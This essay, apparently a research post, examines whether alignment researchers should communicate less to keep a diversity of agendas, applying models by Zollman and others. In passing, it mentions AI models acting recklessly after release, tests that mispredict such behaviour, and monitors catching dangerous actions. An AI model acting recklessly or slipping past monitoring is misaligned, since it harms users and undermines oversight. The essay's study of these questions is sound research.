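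Chen and colleagues provide fairly limited evidence about future models. Their main target models had 2 to 7 billion parameters, and they did not test whether the improvements would survive long training on other tasks. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 developed training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. This data raised the early version's alignment score to 65 percent, close to the released model's 72 percent. But the experiment used Petri audits both to guide that work and to score the result, so any error in Petri would affect both.

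The favourable evidence is therefore strongest for known failures in similar models. Choosing between agendas also requires predictions about new failures in more capable models, where the evidence is thinner and less favourable. But four incidents at one company cannot show how often tests mislead, especially since a test that correctly predicts good behaviour does not lead to an investigation.

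Developers could collect better evidence by publishing predictions before release. They could rank several models by how often they expect each to act recklessly, then compare the ranking with records of what the models did in use. With five models, a random ranking has only a 1 in 120 chance of being completely right, so even a small test would be informative.

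## Which assumptions of the model alignment research breaks

Some people have argued that AI safety researchers should communicate less. In comments on an effective altruism forum, one participant compared constant contact among researchers to interbreeding that stops a species from specialising. The example was an island's palm trees, which descended from one wind-pollinated species. Soils differed across the island, and a cross between palms suited to different soils did poorly on both. Once some palms began to flower at a different time from the rest, each group could adapt to its own soil.

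On this view, researchers who try to keep up with every popular topic have less time for their own. They may also drop an unusual idea early because their peers disapprove. The commenter proposed many small, close-knit groups connected through a few central hubs. Even if most groups went wrong, one success that everybody could verify would be enough.

*How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2022) connects landscape models of group search to the biologist Sewall Wright's 1932 argument that partly isolated subgroups help a population preserve different adaptations.

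The commenter called the problem "Zollman-like" and more general than the Zollman effect, and the two arguments differ in important ways. Zollman's agents all face the same question, so their disagreement is useful only until they find the answer, whereas the palms face different soils and should stay different. Zollman's agents also spend no time reading results, while the forum argument depends on how long reading takes. If keeping up with one colleague takes 20 minutes a month, a member of a complete network of 100 spends 33 hours a month on it, compared with 40 minutes for a member of a cycle. Reading time in a complete network grows with the size of the community, whereas the Zollman effect fades. A large field could therefore have a reason to communicate less even where Zollman's model gives it almost none, though good summaries would save much of the same time.

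The analogy is weakened by the fact that a researcher can read an idea and reject it, whereas a palm can't block pollen from the wrong soil. The comments also contain no data on whether heavy communication has reduced specialisation. Participants in another forum discussion complained of the opposite problem, that alignment researchers prefer developing their own ideas to reading and building on other people's.

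### One winner

In Zollman's model, one option is better, and a community succeeds only if everyone adopts it. But alignment agendas can be complementary. Suppose monitoring catches 80 percent of an AI system's dangerous actions and a test based on interpretability catches 60 percent. If their misses are independent, together they catch 92 percent. If the community correctly judged monitoring to be better and everyone moved to it, they would catch only 80 percent.

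In a small real example from Google DeepMind, simple probes outperformed sparse autoencoders, but the researchers had used autoencoder features to clean the probes' training data.

Wu and O'Connor give a medical example in which drug B is worse than drug A but works extremely well combined with a third treatment. Doctors who had stopped using B would never find this out. For problems like this, Wu and O'Connor recommend continuing to explore options that are clearly worse on their own, which goes well beyond what the bandit model requires.

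Crowding is another reason to want a lasting mix of agendas. Suppose an agenda's output grows with the square root of the number of people working on it, and agenda B is 80 percent as productive as agenda A at any given size. The best division of 100 researchers is 61 on A and 39 on B, which produces 28 percent more than putting everyone on A. If the community gets the ranking backwards and puts 61 on B, it loses only about 2.5 percent of the best possible output. The square root is only an illustration. But whenever returns diminish this quickly, a mistake about which agenda is better reduces output only slightly, so the community has less reason to accept a long delay to avoid one.

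Complementary agendas therefore strengthen the case for diversity, but not the case for using sparse links to get it. Bala and Goyal's theorem implies that everyone in a connected network eventually settles on the same option if the payoffs differ, and linking people in a cycle only delays this. To maintain a mix of agendas, somebody has to assign people to different ones or pay them to stay there.

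Researchers also need contact with each other to discover that two agendas work well together. Wu and O'Connor describe an experiment by Derex and Boyd in which teams of six built new technologies out of earlier ones. When all six members saw every innovation, the teams failed to reach the most advanced technologies. Less connected teams were much more likely to reach them, because small groups followed different paths and then combined what they had found. This supports the forum proposal of separate groups with links between them more than it supports a general reduction in sharing.

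### Fixed payoffs and a fixed list of options

In Zollman's simulations, option B succeeds at the same rate no matter how much work anyone has done on it. A new alignment agenda usually starts with crude tools, so its early results can understate what it will eventually achieve. Jørgensen and Hansen, for instance, got much better steering from sparse autoencoders than earlier researchers had, partly by choosing better features.

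Frey and Šešelja let the theories' success rates change over time. The better theory starts with a success rate of 0.5 and the worse one with 0.499. Every 100 rounds, the better theory's rate moves a thousandth of the remaining distance towards 1, and the worse theory's moves a thousandth of the remaining distance towards 0. After 1,000 rounds, the gap has grown from 0.001 to about 0.011. Scientists who have settled on the worse theory eventually notice that it is failing. Since nobody stays wrong forever, Frey and Šešelja measured how long communities took to get the answer right instead of how often they did.

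The cycle lost its advantage over the complete network if scientists waited to switch theories until the rival had looked better for ten rounds, or if they treated theories within 0.1 of each other as equally good. But Frey and Šešelja also looked separately at runs that resembled the history of peptic ulcers, in which both theories had supporters at the start and the community later agreed on the wrong one. In those runs, the wrong consensus ended sooner in the cycle even when scientists were slow to switch, though making scientists slow to switch could help more than changing the network.

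In this model, theories improve on a fixed schedule, whether or not anybody works on them. If improvement depends on work, abandoning an agenda also stops it from improving. A new calculation shows how that affects the value of separation. Suppose a new agenda's methods succeed 40 percent of the time until researchers have completed a certain number of trials, and 60 percent after that, while the established alternative succeeds 50 percent of the time. Ten teams each start with a credence of 0.9 in the new agenda, reconsider after every trial and don't account for its immaturity.

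| Trials needed before the agenda improves | Chance of abandoning it with full sharing | Chance that all ten isolated teams abandon it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | less than 0.1% |
| 50 | 88% | 27% |
| 150 | 99% | 95% |

Isolation helps a great deal if an agenda's immature period is short. If the period is long, early results discourage nearly every team, because they all use the same crude methods. Isolated teams also have to improve those methods separately. If the agenda needs 150 trials to mature, each isolated team must run all 150, while ten teams that share their methods need to run only 15 each. Sharing therefore gets the teams to a mature agenda ten times faster, provided a funder can persuade them to continue until then. Agendas that improve with work make persistence more valuable, and they weaken the case for sparse sharing when the improvement takes a long time.

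The list of agendas also changes. Alexander (2013), in *Preferential attachment and the search for successful theories*, studied a bandit problem in which theories come and go. Agents who learned only by reinforcement, repeating what had worked before, could not solve it in a reasonable time. Agents solved it when they discounted old successes and also learned from one another through preferential attachment, in which agents tend to link to those who already have many links. Preferential attachment concentrates attention on a few prominent people, which is nearly the reverse of Zollman's advice. Sparse links would also delay news of a promising new agenda. In a cycle of 100 researchers, news that travels one link a month takes 50 months to reach the opposite side.

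### Evidence only from adherents

A community in Zollman's model gets stuck because only people who choose B produce evidence about it. In alignment research, people who doubt a method often test it anyway, if only to compare it with their own. After Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority in 2025, other groups kept testing them and reported favourable and unfavourable results in 2026.

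Work on one agenda can also produce evidence about another. Wu and O'Connor note that bandit models usually treat options as independent, while scientific theories are often related, and a single test can sometimes decide between two of them. For example, a new benchmark for deception could test every method meant to reduce it.

Outside testing weakens the case for sparse sharing, much as occasional exploration did in Kummerfeld and Zollman's model. It also works best with open communication, because outsiders can test only what developers have published. But outside testing protects some agendas much better than others. Anyone with modest computing power can test a sparse autoencoder on an open model. Few people outside an AI company can test a control method on that company's most advanced system, and nobody can run a benchmark on a theoretical agenda that has not yet produced a method.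 Critics also usually test a method without spending months improving it, so they can miss the potential of an immature one.

### Free choice of the most promising option

Each of Zollman's agents works on whatever she thinks best and switches as soon as her opinion changes. According to Wu and O'Connor, real scientists also choose topics for credit, funding, popularity and curiosity, and a laboratory's existing equipment and ideas limit what it can do next.

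Switching is slow in alignment research too. In Frey and Šešelja's general results, a ten-round delay removed the cycle's advantage. If a round lasts a month, that delay is shorter than a one-year grant. Many alignment researchers also have an employer that decides which agendas its teams pursue.

A funder can also choose to fund an agenda that most people doubt, and effective altruist donors have traditionally looked for neglected work. Even one securely funded team working on such an agenda removes the main reason for sparse sharing in the bandit model, provided that it publishes its results.

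A dominant funder can also have the opposite effect. In the benchmark used earlier, ten isolated teams with random starting beliefs all end up with the worse option in 2.6 percent of cases. If one funder makes a single decision for six of them, only five independent decisions remain and the figure rises to 16 percent. This happens even if the six teams never communicate, so removing links between them would not prevent it. It could be prevented by having more funders, or by a funder committing in advance to keep some doubtful agendas going.

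Wu and O'Connor suggest several ways for funders to do this:

- They could give long-term grants to laboratories that would otherwise lose support for unpopular work.
- They could compensate researchers who take on unlikely projects, since these researchers have less chance of getting credit for a discovery.
- They could use weighted lotteries, in which favoured proposals have the best chance but others sometimes win. Lotteries suit fields where experts disagree about what is promising.

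How well this would work in alignment depends on who funds the research. Businesses fund about 72 percent of research and development in the United States and carry out 75 percent of it, according to figures that Wu and O'Connor cite. Philanthropic funders can coordinate, but they can't decide what AI companies work on, so they may have to concentrate on the agendas that companies neglect.

### Sharing results and sharing opinions

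Most complaints about herding in AI safety are that researchers adopt the views of a few respected figures, or avoid ideas that would lower their status. Zollman's model does not describe this kind of herding, because his agents never hear one another's opinions.

Philosophers have mixed up the two problems too. Rosenstock and colleagues quote Michael Strevens, who cited Zollman to suggest that scientists should not learn too much about "their colleagues' beliefs" if "a few authoritative pronouncements" would reduce diversity. That may be good advice, but Zollman's simulations limited the sharing of experimental results, not beliefs.

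Researchers can defer to each other less without sharing less data. Suppose ten researchers each have one independent result, and each result points to the better agenda with probability 0.6. If everyone adopts the opinion of a senior colleague who has seen only her own result, the community is right 60 percent of the time. If they share all ten results and follow the majority, breaking ties with a coin toss, they are right 73 percent of the time. If they hide their results from each other, each researcher is right only 60 percent of the time. The senior colleague's opinion adds nothing once everyone has seen the result behind it, so the community does best by sharing the data and ignoring her opinion.

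A respected researcher's opinion may also reflect years of experience that she has never written down, so her colleagues would lose information by ignoring it. They could ask for her reasons and record their own judgements before hearing hers.

Unlike counts of successes, real evidence is also open to interpretation. Wu and O'Connor point out that scientists can reasonably disagree about what the evidence shows and which datasets are comparable. Two alignment researchers who read the same negative result may conclude that the agenda has failed or that the experiment used the wrong task. This disagreement preserves some diversity even when everybody shares everything, provided that researchers don't simply adopt the most prestigious interpretation.

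Sharing in alignment research is already uneven, because AI companies can read everything that universities and independent groups publish while keeping some of their own results private. Wu and O'Connor describe a model by Wu in which a small group that withheld its evidence reached true beliefs more often than the others. The others had less evidence, so they kept testing poor options for longer, and the small group learned from their results. In some cases the researchers who shared ended up preferring the worse theory. If AI companies are in the position of the small group, limiting what public researchers share would not correct the imbalance. Wu and O'Connor suggest requiring companies to publish after a set period, which would preserve some of their incentive to do the research.

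### Time

Zollman's communities can take as long as they need, but alignment researchers may not have much time. Forecasts of when AI will do most intellectual work as well as people vary widely. A fast forecast of, say, 2028 would give researchers about two years, and a slow one of 2050 would give them about 24. After that, AI systems may do the research themselves, or it may be too late for the choice of agenda to matter.

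Nobody knows how long a round lasts in alignment research. A month is a reasonable guess for a small experiment but probably too short for a test of a whole agenda. At one month per round, Rosenstock and colleagues' complete network of 100 agents agrees in 20 months, four months before the fast deadline. Their cycle takes about 165 years to agree, which is more than 140 years after even the slow deadline.

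Suppose a community that makes the right choice benefits from it every month from agreement until the deadline. If it chooses correctly with probability p, agrees in month t and has a deadline in month T, its expected number of useful months is p(T − t). The slower network is worth the delay only if its expected number is higher. The complete network of 100 is right 99.12 percent of the time, so even a perfectly accurate alternative could take only about one extra day under the fast view and ten extra weeks under the slow one.

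Smaller communities have more accuracy to gain from a cycle and lose less time. The table gives the deadline beyond which a cycle would be better. The rows for ten agents are new estimates that combine Zollman's success rates with the formula for information per researcher-round. They use the shortest plausible time for the cycle, in which every agent tests B throughout.

| Community | Complete network agrees | Cycle agrees | Cycle's advantage | Deadline at which the cycle pays off |
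|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 agents, original settings | 20 months | 165 years | 0.88 points | about 18,500 years |
| 10 agents, original settings | 12 years | 40 years | 8 points | about 350 years |
| 10 agents, ten times the information per round | 14 months | 4 years | at most 8 points | at least 35 years |
| The same, but agreement requires a credence of only 0.95 | 7 months | 22 months | at most 8 points | at least 16 years |

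The last row is the most favourable to sparse sharing and probably the most realistic, because researchers rarely wait until they are 99.99 percent certain before committing to an agenda. In that row, a cycle would be worthwhile under the slow view but not the fast one. If the advantage were 2 points instead of 8, the cycle would take about 62 years to produce a net benefit, and it would not be worthwhile under either view.

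These calculations probably exaggerate the harm from delay. They count the months before agreement as wasted, although some teams would be developing the better agenda during that time. Faster experiments would also shorten the delay. If automated researchers could complete a round in a day, the cycle of 100 would agree in about five and a half years, but that would still be too late under the fast view.

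A community can also choose something between a cycle and a complete network. Suppose each of the ten agents in the last row saw six sets of results per round instead of three or ten. Agreement would take about 11 months, only four more than with full sharing. If this network provided half of the cycle's advantage, it would be worth using with a deadline of about nine years. The figure of half is a guess, since nobody appears to have simulated this case.

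Researchers could instead separate for a short time and then share everything. Wu and O'Connor use the example of the Event Horizon Telescope, whose four imaging teams worked in isolation with different methods before comparing their pictures of a black hole. The separation made it less likely that one team's mistake would influence the others. This benefit differs from the Zollman effect because the separation protected the diversity of tests of a single question, not the diversity of theories. In the ten-agent community from the table's last row, a one-month separation would have to raise the success rate by about 0.3 percentage points to be worthwhile under the slow view, and by about 5 points under the fast view.
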